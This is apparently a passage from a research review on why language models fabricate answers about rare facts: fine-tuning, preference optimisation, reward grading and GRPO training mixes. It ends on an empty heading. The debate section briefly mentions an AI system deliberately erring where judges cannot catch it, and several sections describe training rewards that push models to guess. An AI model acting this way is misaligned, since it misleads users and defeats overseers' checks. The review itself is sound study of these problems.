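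This extends the earlier steering results to a newer model, but it does not show that the same mechanism normally controls whether Gemma abstains. Brzezinka applied the change throughout the reply and used the same athletes to find the direction and to test it. Familiarity cannot be the only influence on abstention. Gemma abstained in more than half of its answers about real people but in only 3% of those about cities, which looks more like a tendency to abstain on biographical questions than an effect of what it can recall.

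Models differ in how often they refuse to answer questions about little-known people. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how widely language models recognise people's names, found that refusals were common for little-known groups and close to zero for universally known ones. But some models it tested never refused and always produced a confident biography.

None of these experiments directly tests for a peak in the middle. A direct test would need a model that often abstains, entities from the whole range of popularity, and separate counts of correct answers, false answers and abstentions at each level. Ferrando and colleagues excluded the partly known entities that matter most here, and the models in the Bielik study almost never abstained.

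### Popularity is visible before the answer begins

Zhong and colleagues tested whether two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, internally represent how popular a paper is. They trained a linear formula, called a probe, to predict the paper's citation count on a logarithmic scale from each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had named any authors.

The probe explained 62% of the variation in citations using Qwen's activations and 59% using Mistral's. Similar predictions explained 13% using only the wording of the title, and 4% using details such as the field, year and number of authors. The models' activations therefore contained a good deal of information about how well known a paper was, beyond what the title would tell someone unfamiliar with it.

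The models made errors less often on papers that the probe rated as more prominent. Zhong and colleagues estimate that the internal signal accounts for 67% of the association between citations and errors in Qwen and 52% in Mistral. These estimates depend on causal assumptions, so an experiment is more informative. When the researchers suppressed the signal, the models made more errors on papers whose authors they had otherwise named correctly. Random changes of the same size caused fewer errors.

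Both models thus had information that could have identified obscure papers before generating any names. However, the prompt required a list of authors, so the models could not use that information to abstain.

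## How does post-training change answers about rare facts?

Post-training can teach a model to use what it learned in pretraining, to abstain when it lacks a fact, or to guess. It reduces some errors. For example, OpenAI's 2025 paper notes that post-training makes models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But each of its usual stages can also make answers about little-known facts less reliable, for different reasons.

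### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Some of the replies used for supervised fine-tuning will contain facts the model doesn't know. Researchers long suspected that such examples teach a model to state things it doesn't know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model.

The researchers first sorted facts by how well the model knew them. They put each question to the model in ten different prompts, recording its most probable answer and 16 random samples each time. A fact was "highly known" if the most probable answer was always right, as it was when the model was asked who founded Science of Mind (Ernest Holmes). A fact was "unknown" if the model never gave the right answer, even in the samples, as with the location of Benedict (Hubbard County). Two other categories covered the facts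 in between. About 36% of the facts were unknown.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had memorised the whole set, and its accuracy was lower when the set contained more unknown facts.

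A simple formula fitted these results well:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown examples it has learned. Suppose half the set is known and half unknown. A model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has then learned the unknown half too should score about 36.4%.

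The damage extended to facts the model had known well. When the training set contained only unknown facts, the model answered 96% of the highly known test questions correctly if training stopped early, but only 56% after 50 passes through the data.

Fine-tuning on a fact can also reduce accuracy if the fact was in the pretraining text but the model stored it weakly. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) showed this first in a simulation that controlled how often each entity appeared in pretraining. Fine-tuning on questions about the most popular entities gave accuracy about 10% higher than fine-tuning on the least popular ones, even though the model could recall all the facts in their original format. The gap shrank with more pretraining.

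Their explanation is that a model can answer a question about someone's occupation either by using what it has stored about that person or by ignoring the name and giving a common occupation, such as "actor". If it has stored little about the people in its fine-tuning questions, ignoring the name works about as well, and training strengthens that shortcut. GPT-4 appears to have used this shortcut when it answered "actor" for Tj Singh, who worked in visual effects.

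Ghosal and colleagues analysed the shortcut mathematically in a one-layer transformer. The model gives a wrong answer once its attention to the name drops below a threshold, which is higher for facts it stored more weakly. A slight loss of attention therefore causes errors only on the most weakly stored facts, which tend to be the rare ones.

In tests of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on real questions, fine-tuning on the better-known half of the facts beat fine-tuning on the lesser-known half by 7% on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam), 6% on PopQA and 4% on EntityQuestions. It also did about as well as fine-tuning on all the facts. Training on questions about familiar entities may therefore be a better way to improve answers about obscure ones.

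Training only on the most familiar facts is not ideal either. In the PaLM experiment, training on highly known facts led to 40.5% accuracy, while training on facts that the model got right only under some prompts led to 43.6%. This is compatible with the result for the better-known half of a question set, because that half would probably include both kinds of facts. Together, the two kinds made up 47% of the facts in Gekhman and colleagues' data.

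### What a model says when it lacks the fact

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) examines what form wrong answers take. A model struggles to learn the right answers to unfamiliar training questions, but it can quickly learn what those answers usually look like. Kang and colleagues predicted that it would then give the same kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions.

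Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the answer was B for half the unfamiliar training questions and C for the other half, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over all four letters. On familiar questions outside the training set, the model still favoured the right letter. The less familiar the question, the closer its predictions were to an even split between B and C.

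A second experiment used trivia questions and three sets of training answers:

- When every training question had its true answer, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- When the unfamiliar training questions had "I don't know" as their answer, the model increasingly abstained instead.
- When the training set had just as many "I don't know" answers but they did not track familiarity, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

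Which training questions were answered with "I don't know" therefore mattered more than how many were. A developer who adds that answer to arbitrary questions may get a model that abstains more often, but not specifically on the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

### Why new facts displace old ones

Later work has confirmed the main result on newer models. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The model's accuracy on other facts it had known well peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown ones. When they trained it on known facts alone, it finished at 96%.

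Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations. Fine-tuning might teach a general habit of answering regardless of knowledge, the new facts might use up limited capacity, or they might interfere with similar facts already in the model. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers taught the model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

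The model learned all the new facts, whether they used realistic names or codes. With a million realistic names, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points, but with codes it never fell by more than four points. Neither a general habit of answering nor a shortage of capacity would predict this difference. In a further test with 10,000 places, the researchers gradually mixed code fragments into the realistic names. As the names became less name-like, the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and finally 2.1 for pure codes.

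Their explanation treats the model as a memory in which similar names have overlapping representations. Teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece also makes "Greece" slightly more probable for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the two names. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy when many such nudges together exceed the lead that "Italy" had over the other countries. In their approximation, the chance of forgetting a fact rises as this ratio falls:

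lead of the right answer ÷ (learning rate × √(S ÷ d))

S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact, and d is the size of the representation. Quadrupling the number of new facts while keeping their average squared overlap the same would therefore double the typical disturbance.

Right answers probably have a smaller lead over other answers when the fact is rare. If so, the formula implies that fine-tuning will erase rare facts first. The main experiments do not test this, because Kaplan and colleagues measured forgetting on facts that the model had consistently got right.

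Two papers describe how fine-tuning on some facts can affect answers about others. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2023) reports that fine-tuned models answered too often with rare entities from the training set and too seldom with common entities that were underrepresented in it. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

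Kaplan and colleagues also found two ways to limit the loss. The first is to update only the model's attention layers. Trained this way, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and kept its accuracy on old facts at 93%. The second, self-distillation, penalises the model when its output probabilities drift from those of a copy saved early in training. This cut the loss from about 15 points to two, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

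Ordinary fine-tuning data contain a much smaller proportion of new facts than the data in these experiments. When the researchers used 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction set, standard fine-tuning left accuracy on a set of test facts 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below its starting level. With self-distillation, accuracy ended 3.1 points above its starting level. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) also reproduced the effect of unknown facts in open-domain instruction data. The harm therefore seems real but fairly modest in normal fine-tuning, especially if developers stop early.

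### Wrong answers become more confident

These experiments count wrong answers, but post-training also changes how much probability a model gives to them. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 questions, 12,509 from PopQA and the rest from TriviaQA.

They measured a model's confidence in an answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. A two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9 and 1 has a confidence of √0.9, or about 0.949, just below their threshold of 0.95. This confidence is separate from how the answer is worded, so a user who sees only the reply would not know that a wrong answer had high probability, but software that filters out low-probability answers would let it through.

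The table gives the number of wrong answers above the threshold. The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, give the share of answers above the threshold that were wrong.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Increase | Share wrong, base | Share wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14-fold | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35-fold | 3% | 26% |
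| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 16-fold | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 10-fold | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20-fold | 4% | 23% |

The increases are so large partly because the base models made hardly any confident errors. Confident correct answers also became more common, so the last two columns are a better guide to how much to trust a confident answer. After post-training, 83% to 95% of each model's wrong answers were still below the threshold.

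On PopQA, the rate of confident errors peaked among entities whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month. That range includes both almost unread and fairly popular pages, so it locates the peak only roughly. The result loosely fits the idea that a model is most likely to fabricate an answer when it has learned a name but not the fact in question. For the most obscure names, a model may still guess, but with less confidence.

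It is unclear whether post-training also made the models less accurate. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points in all five pairs in the main results, but rose in all four of the pairs covered in the appendix. Even the base version of Mistral 7B scored differently, with about 52% of questions right in one set of results and about 36% in the other, probably because of some difference in prompting or grading. The large rise in confident errors appears in both sets, so it is more certain than the change in accuracy.

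### Chat format or training?

Part of the rise comes from the chat format, the markers and instructions that surround a question to an assistant. Huang and colleagues tested this by also giving three post-trained models the question without the chat format.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
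| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that changes to the models' parameters account for most of the overconfidence. Their counts do not really support this, because removing the chat format eliminated about 49% of the additional errors for Mistral, 66% for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The comparison is also imperfect, because the base models received an instruction and two example questions that the bare prompt lacked. Still, even without the chat format, all three post-trained models made at least four times as many confident errors as their base versions, so the parameter changes seem to contribute.

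It is easier to see where the change happens in Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. The base model made 63 confident errors. The number rose to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after preference optimisation and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Over the same stages, the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from about 4% to 8%, 12% and 13%. The answers stayed about three tokens long, so a change in length cannot explain the trend.

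### Near misses and missing facts

When a model is confidently wrong, the right answer may still be among its other likely candidates. Huang and colleagues ranked every possible first token by probability and recorded the rank of the true answer's first token. For confident errors on TriviaQA, whose questions tend to concern better-known subjects than PopQA's, the median rank was 6 in Mistral 7B and 5 in Qwen3 8B. On PopQA, the median ranks were 42 for Mistral and 16 for Qwen3. For about a third of Mistral's confident errors on PopQA, the right token was outside the top 100.

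The two question sets may differ in more than how well known their entities are, and those other differences could contribute to the result. But the comparison suggests that these small models were often able to produce the better-known fact and often lacked the rarer one altogether.

When the researchers sampled ten new answers to the same question, the model repeated the same false answer for 68% of the confident errors. Checking whether a model's answers were consistent therefore worked little better than chance at separating confident errors from confident correct answers. A simple classifier using Mistral's activations from three quarters of the way through the network worked better, ranking a confident correct answer above a confident wrong one about 79% of the time.

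The effect of an instruction to say "I do not know" unless fully confident varied widely between models. It removed 75% of a sample of Qwen3 8B's confident errors, but also 35% of its confident correct answers. For Mistral 7B, it removed 8% of the errors and 3% of the correct answers.

### Limiting preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues trace much of the overconfidence to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains directly on pairs of replies. DPO widens the margin between the preferred reply and the rejected one, relative to a copy of the model from before this stage. The pressure to widen it is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 + eᵐ), where m is the scaled margin. This factor falls from 0.5 when m is 0 to 0.12 when m is 2 and 0.02 when m is 4, but it never reaches zero, so with enough training the margin can grow without limit.

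Training a model to prefer one reply over another is reasonable if what it has already learned shows why that reply is better. If the two replies give different birthdays for someone the model has never encountered, nothing it has learned favours either date. Training can still reduce the loss by making the preferred date more and more probable.

The proof covers preference pairs about missing facts, but it does not show that such pairs caused the confident errors in the tests. When the researchers compared their own 3,000 preference pairs with the test questions, they found only one question in common, and it was trivial. Any effect on the test questions must therefore have spread from training on other material.

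Their remedy puts a ceiling on the margin. Once a pair reaches the ceiling, it stops influencing training. The ceiling is lower when the original model was less certain how to begin its reply:

ceiling = 3.8 × e^(−uncertainty)

Uncertainty here ranges from 0, when a single first token has all the probability, to 1, when every token is equally probable. The ceiling is 3.8 at an uncertainty of 0, about 2.3 at 0.5, and 1.4 at 1.

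On Mistral 7B, the ceiling had little effect in ordinary training and a large effect in very long training. After one pass through the preference data, the model made 1,591 confident errors with the ceiling and 1,630 without it, a reduction of 2.4%. After eight passes, it made 1,559 with the ceiling and 2,409 without it, a reduction of 35.3%. Accuracy after eight passes was also higher with the ceiling, at 47.6% compared with 43.8%.

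The 35.3% is therefore measured against a model that standard DPO had made considerably worse. The model made 1,615 confident errors before this training and 1,480 after ten passes with the ceiling, a drop of only about 8%. The ceiling also made almost no difference to Qwen3 8B, whose margins did not grow much under standard DPO. It looks like a sensible safeguard against excessive preference training, but it does not restore a base model's caution.

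All of these models are small and open, and the standard prompt called for only the name of an entity. The results show that post-training can make token probabilities a poor indicator of error, but not how often a current frontier model would choose to answer if it could abstain.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, a model whose best guess has probability p of being right can expect p points from guessing and zero from abstaining. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. On 1,000 questions about strangers' birthdays, a model that always guesses will earn about three points and make about 997 false statements, while a model that always abstains will score zero and make no false statements.

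OpenAI's 2025 paper argues that most of the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but an abstention could still score lower than a fairly good reply containing a fabrication. A developer who picks the model version with the best benchmark results will therefore tend to pick one that guesses, even if no training reward was designed to encourage guessing.

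Rewards in reinforcement learning can create the same incentive directly. Kang and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B with two reward schemes, both of which gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. In the first scheme, abstaining also scored −3, so guessing was better whenever the model had any chance of being right. In the second, abstaining scored 0, so guessing was better only when that chance was above 60%. As questions became less familiar, the model trained with the first scheme guessed more often, while the model trained with the second abstained more often.

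The incentive works somewhat differently in GRPO, an algorithm that many developers now use to train reasoning models. GRPO compares several rollouts for the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model produces eight rollouts for a question about a minor sculptor, and one gives the right birthplace, four give wrong ones and three abstain. Under right-or-wrong grading, the correct rollout gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0. GRPO then subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the correct guess a value of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4, so training discourages the abstentions as much as the wrong answers.

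If none of the eight sampled answers to a question is correct, they all receive zero reward and the question has no effect on training. Training with right-or-wrong rewards therefore directly encourages guessing only on questions the model sometimes answers correctly. For facts so rare that the model's guesses are almost never correct, any increase in guessing has to carry over from easier questions.

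### Rewarding false statements along the way

A rollout can contain false statements and still reach the right answer, and a reward for the final answer reinforces those statements too. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) give the example of a model that correctly names Mount Everest after suggesting that the mountain is in Arizona and then retracting the claim. They tested whether models later remember such statements as facts.

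They trained six open models with GRPO on two sets of questions, one from TriviaQA and one about a collection of stories and articles that had been added to the models' training data in an earlier round of additional pretraining. For each training question that had both right and wrong rollouts, a second language model picked a false statement from a correct rollout and turned it into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement and three other plausible answers as the options. For the Everest example, the question would ask where the mountain is and include Arizona among the options.

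After training on a rollout that contained a false statement, the models chose that statement 4.83 percentage points more often, averaged over the rest of the run. For false statements from questions outside the training set, the change was 0.17 points. Another control used false statements from rollouts with wrong final answers, which GRPO discourages. The models generally chose these as often as before or less often. Together, the controls are good evidence that the reward caused the increase.

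| | Trained questions | Untrained questions |
|---|---|---|
| Stories and articles | +5.66 points | +0.47 points |
| TriviaQA | +4.01 points | −0.13 points |

Retracting a false statement did not help, since on TriviaQA the models recalled statements they had retracted about as well as those they had not. The effect also lasted through a second pass of training. A common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point reduced the effect by only about half a point.

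The models also rejected these statements less often. When the researchers replaced one of the options with "None of the above", the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the reward than before, averaged across all the reinforced false statements. The rate did not change consistently for the untrained questions.

Memorisation was strongest for questions with few correct rollouts. GRPO may explain this too, because it gives a correct rollout more weight when the others fail. With eight rollouts, a single correct one has an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 for each correct rollout when half are correct. A lucky answer to a hard question would therefore strongly reinforce any false statements that came before it.

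Hard questions and questions about rare entities probably overlap, but they are not necessarily the same, and Atmakuru and Goyal did not measure popularity. The rarest facts may not show this effect, because a model that never reaches the right answer has no correct rollout for training to reinforce. If so, the facts most at risk would be moderately rare ones that a model occasionally gets right.

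The size of the problem for users is also uncertain, because choosing a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. The models did, however, give the reinforced statements higher probability when the researchers tested them without options. About a fifth of the TriviaQA items the researchers checked happened to include the true answer among the options. In those 39 cases, the models' choices of the truth fell from 27 to 15 over one pass of training, while their choices of the falsehood rose from 8 to 14. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a memorised falsehood can displace a fact the model had learned.

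Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the rewarded reasoning contained false statements, depending on the model and question set. The same training improved the models' accuracy on new questions by an average of about nine points for the stories and three for TriviaQA after two passes. But it also made the models memorise falsehoods, which a score based only on final answers would not reveal.

### Does training for reasoning make models guess more?

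Atmakuru and Goyal cite several studies in which reasoning models hallucinated more than comparable models without reasoning. One of those studies attributes this to unstable training updates, the randomness that helps a model explore different answers, and a tendency to settle on poor solutions. Another plausible cause is that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing.

Reasoning before answering can also help a model recall facts it would otherwise miss, as WikiProfile showed for the less popular facts in Wikipedia. The same training could therefore help a model answer more questions about rare entities correctly but also make it less likely to abstain when recall fails, and a single accuracy score would not show the drop in abstention.

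Training a model to reason does not determine how often it abstains. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini both reason before they answer and were about equally accurate on SimpleQA, but only GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained often.

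## How often do post-training prompts and rewards reach rare facts?

If few post-training prompts are about minor rivers or little-cited scholars, a model could keep inventing answers about them while barely lowering its average reward. The published training data offer some support for this idea, but nobody seems to have counted how many prompts concern rare facts, and the largest commercial developers do not publish their full prompt mixes.

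### What the published mixes contain

The most detailed records come from two families of open models, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, both from the Allen Institute for AI. *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025) list the sources of the prompts for each stage. The table's Olmo figures are for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the percentages are calculated from the published counts. WildChat is a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.

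| Model and stage | Prompts | Listed under maths or coding | From WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning | 939,344 | 51% | 11% |
| Tülu 3, preference optimisation | 425,145 | 12% | 24% |
| Tülu 3, reinforcement learning | 29,946 | 50% | 0% |
| Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2,253,916 | 72% | 3% |
| Olmo 3, preference optimisation | 200,000 | 21% | 20% |
| Olmo 3, reinforcement learning | 104,869 | 51% | 7% |

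Tülu 3's reinforcement learning did not test factual recall. Half of its prompts were maths problems, and the other half were instructions with constraints that a program could check. In the fine-tuning data, 11% of the prompts are categorised as "knowledge recall", but many of these probably don't require recall. About 15,000 of the 105,000 prompts in this category are about tables or scientific papers, and probably include the text the model needs. The rest come from FLAN, a large compilation of standard language tasks, which may include some questions that the model has to answer from memory.

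Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used a wider range of prompts. About a fifth of them (21,387) were general chat, drawn equally from WildChat, Tülu 3's fine-tuning data and a set of college-level exam questions with known answers. This fifth probably contains most of the questions about rare facts, but their number is unknown.

Even when a prompt is about a rare entity, developers may not have checked the facts in the reply. Olmo's developers used DeepSeek R1 to write replies to the WildChat prompts for fine-tuning. They checked whether code ran and whether replies followed precise instructions, but they describe no similar check of facts in chat replies. For preference optimisation, they took the preferred replies from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. If the larger model made up a birthday and the smaller one replied that it didn't know, the pair would train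 Olmo to prefer the made-up answer.

More recent open models are trained on a broader mix of tasks. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with 37 datasets in 21 environments. Its successor, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), adds office work and search to a list that includes coding, maths, science, safety and chat. Neither lists recalling facts without a search tool as a separate domain, though science and chat prompts could include some recall.

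Badhe and colleagues describe the data used to train reward models as "heavily biased towards the head", but they give no counts. They expect this bias to make models lose rare details and hedge or abstain on obscure questions. Even if they are right about the data, models will not necessarily fabricate more.

### Question sets for factuality training

Researchers who train models to be factual often use Natural Questions, TriviaQA or both. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on Natural Questions to abstain when they lacked an answer. Atmakuru and Goyal used TriviaQA to study false statements in reasoning. Unlike the full mixes, these two datasets have been analyzed for popularity, through the document counts by Kandpal and colleagues.

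TriviaQA and Natural Questions both appear to be easier than PopQA, which contains many less popular entities. In tests by Gao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 72% of TriviaQA questions and 39% of Natural Questions. *Tulu 3* reports that it correctly answered only 20% of PopQA questions. The prompts and grading differed, so the gaps are only approximate. Still, a model trained on TriviaQA will mostly practise on facts that are better known than those in PopQA.

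The claim that rare facts make up a tiny share of training prompts comes from open models and research datasets, so it could be wrong for commercial models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Atmakuru and Goyal note that both companies and academic researchers use knowledge questions in reinforcement learning. The two Gemini 4 models with the lowest guess rates have also clearly learned to avoid most guesses, whether by training on very hard questions or by generalizing from other questions.

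### What users ask about

Real users do ask about obscure things. Zhao and colleagues found that about half of the entities they took from WildChat had no Wikipedia page. This figure counts each entity once, however many people asked about it. If a thousand people asked about Nigeria and one asked about the Jeyam Driving School, half of the entities would be obscure, but only one question in 1,001 would be about an obscure entity.

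The sample also leaves out some of the most obscure entities, because Zhao and colleagues removed those for which a web search found no usable pages. However, many mentions of a name in chat logs are not factual questions. When Olmo's developers assembled 57,819 general prompts, one character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times, and WildChat contained so much role-play that they limited each character to ten prompts.

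It is therefore unclear what share of users' questions concern rare facts, or how far this exceeds the share in training. WildChat prompts are in both open mixes, so at least some training questions resemble those of users. But for reinforcement learning, Olmo's developers kept only WildChat prompts that were in English and did not require reasoning, and these made up 7% of the final set.

### How a small share can hide a high error rate

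Suppose rare facts make up a share *p* of the training prompts, and the model fabricates on a fraction *e* of them. These fabrications add *p* × *e* to its average error. If the best possible model would abstain instead and otherwise answer in the same way, a model whose average error is within *ε* of the best can still fabricate on a fraction of rare questions as high as:

*e* = *ε* ÷ *p*

For example, if 0.2% of training prompts are about rare facts and the model fabricates on 60% of them, its average error rises by only 0.12 percentage points. But if 5% of users' questions are about rare facts, 3% of all answers will be fabrications about them. The next table keeps the increase in average error at 0.12 points and changes only the share of training prompts that are about rare facts.

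| Rare facts as a share of training prompts | Highest possible fabrication rate on rare facts | Resulting fabrications as a share of users' answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 60% | 3% |
| 1% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 0.12% |

These numbers are invented to give a sense of scale. In Olmo's reinforcement learning, 0.2% would be about 210 prompts. A developer could easily overlook a 0.12-point change in an average score, because even PopQA, the most stable benchmark in *Olmo 3*, had a standard deviation of about 0.16 points between repeated runs.

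The formula assumes that training penalises fabrication more than abstention. Right-or-wrong grading gives both a score of zero, so a model could fabricate freely even if every training question were about a rare fact. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions with right-or-wrong rewards. Its correct answers rose from 23% to 37%, but its wrong answers rose from 45% to 63%, because it stopped abstaining altogether. Adding more rare questions without changing the reward might therefore increase fabrication.

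The formula also assumes that nothing the model learns from other prompts transfers to rare facts, which is clearly too strong because the same parameters produce all of its answers. The Qwen model trained on Natural Questions also stopped abstaining on biomedical questions it had not trained on, where it had previously abstained 22% of the time. Tülu 3's reinforcement learning had no prompts dedicated to factual recall, but Huang and colleagues found that the model's confident errors on factual questions increased during that stage. Caution can also carry over from other questions, so *ε* ÷ *p* is the highest fabrication rate that a good average allows, not a prediction.

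Reinforcement learning changed Tülu 3's accuracy on PopQA by at most 0.2 percentage points at each of the three model sizes. In Olmo 3 32B, however, accuracy fell from 37.0% after preference optimisation to 31.9% after reinforcement learning, and to 30.9% after a longer run. That drop is far larger than the usual variation between runs, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model made more errors or abstained more often.

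### Rare errors in work on debate

A similar problem arises in scalable oversight, the study of how people can give accurate feedback to AI systems whose work they cannot easily judge. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge's verdict determines their rewards. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained this way is safe enough to do AI research inside a company.

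Buhl and colleagues argue that if both debaters come close to their best strategies, and several other assumptions hold, the system should err in at most a small fraction of cases. That fraction is an average, so the errors could all be of one kind. They consider that a system might deliberately err where the judges cannot catch it, and they assume that each error has the worst possible result. They therefore limit the main argument to low-stakes settings, where a few errors cannot do serious harm. They had in mind a protocol called prover-estimator debate, whose soundness argument in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) is also relative to a given distribution of inputs.

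The idea of a low-stakes setting comes from Paul Christiano's 2021 post *low stakes alignment*. If no single decision matters much, developers can train a system on the decisions that arise in practice and focus on its average performance. When the kinds of decision change, the system may do badly for a while, but continued training on the new decisions should correct it.

Buhl and colleagues give a version of this result in which the total loss over *T* decisions grows no faster than the square root of *T* if the training objective is perfect. Suppose the limit is exactly √*T* errors. The system could then make up to 1,000 errors over a million questions. If 2,000 of those questions concerned rare facts, it could get half of them wrong. Over 100 million questions, it could make up to 10,000 errors. At the same proportion, 200,000 questions would concern rare facts, and it could get at most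 5% of them wrong. Continued training would gradually reduce the error rate even on rare questions.

This work is about problems such as sabotaged research, so I am inferring how it applies to rare facts. It suggests that developers should train on the questions users ask, which in the earlier example would raise the share of rare facts from 0.2% to 5%. But the training also needs judges who reliably reward correct answers, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be one of the hardest parts. They also note that debate has improved accuracy mainly in experiments where the debaters had information that the judge lacked. If neither debater has learned a minor sculptor's birthday, a debate between them is unlikely to reveal it.

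### When a rare question teaches nothing

Including a rare question in training does not guarantee that the model will learn from it. Under GRPO, a question whose rollouts all get the same reward provides no gradient, the signal that tells the algorithm how to change the parameters. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, gives the probability of this. If each of *G* rollouts has a chance *s* of being correct, it is:

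*s*ᴳ + (1 − *s*)ᴳ

The first term is the chance that all the rollouts are right, and the second is the chance that they are all wrong. With eight rollouts that each have a 2% chance of being right, the second term is 0.98⁸, or about 85%.

| Chance that a rollout is correct | Groups with no gradient, 8 rollouts | Groups with no gradient, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a guessed birthday) | 98% | 96% |
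| 2% | 85% | 72% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |

Both *Nemotron 3 Ultra* and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) report using 16 rollouts for each prompt. A model that answers a prompt correctly 2% of the time would need 35 rollouts to have an even chance of producing at least one correct answer.

The problem is also common in mathematics. Koyluoglu tested Qwen3-1.7B on 37,970 maths problems before training, and it got all eight attempts right or all eight wrong on 51.4% of them. If rare facts made up 0.2% of the prompts in a mix and the other prompts behaved like these maths problems, only about 0.06% of the groups that provided a gradient would concern rare facts.

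Among the groups that do provide a gradient, some have more influence than others. Koyluoglu proves that the total size of the adjustments GRPO assigns to a group's rollouts is proportional to the standard deviation of their rewards. Averaged over many groups of eight rollouts, a question with a 2% chance of success therefore has about 11% of the influence of a question with a 50% chance. Olmo's developers removed a GRPO step that gives extra weight to groups with nearly uniform rewards, which further reduces the relative influence of very hard questions.

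According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a prompt with no correct rollout gives no gradient under GRPO, two other common algorithms or the paper's own method. Some developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and this penalty still applies when all the rewards are equal. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a model trained only on maths problems that it had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts received almost no signal from the reward. The penalty dominated the updates and mostly kept the model close to its starting point.

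A group without a correct answer can still be useful if it contains both wrong answers and abstentions, and abstaining earns a higher reward than answering wrongly. Gao and colleagues found that such groups were common, making up the largest category of groups that mixed abstentions with other replies. Right-or-wrong grading gets no signal from these groups, even though the model guesses in some replies and abstains in others.

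Rewarding abstention may have no effect if a model almost never abstains. With a 1% chance of abstaining, about 92% of groups of eight sampled answers will contain no abstention to reinforce. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding "I don't know" reduced wrong answers on multiple-choice questions, but in the open-ended test the models gave that reply too rarely for the algorithm to reinforce it.

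### Filters that remove hard questions

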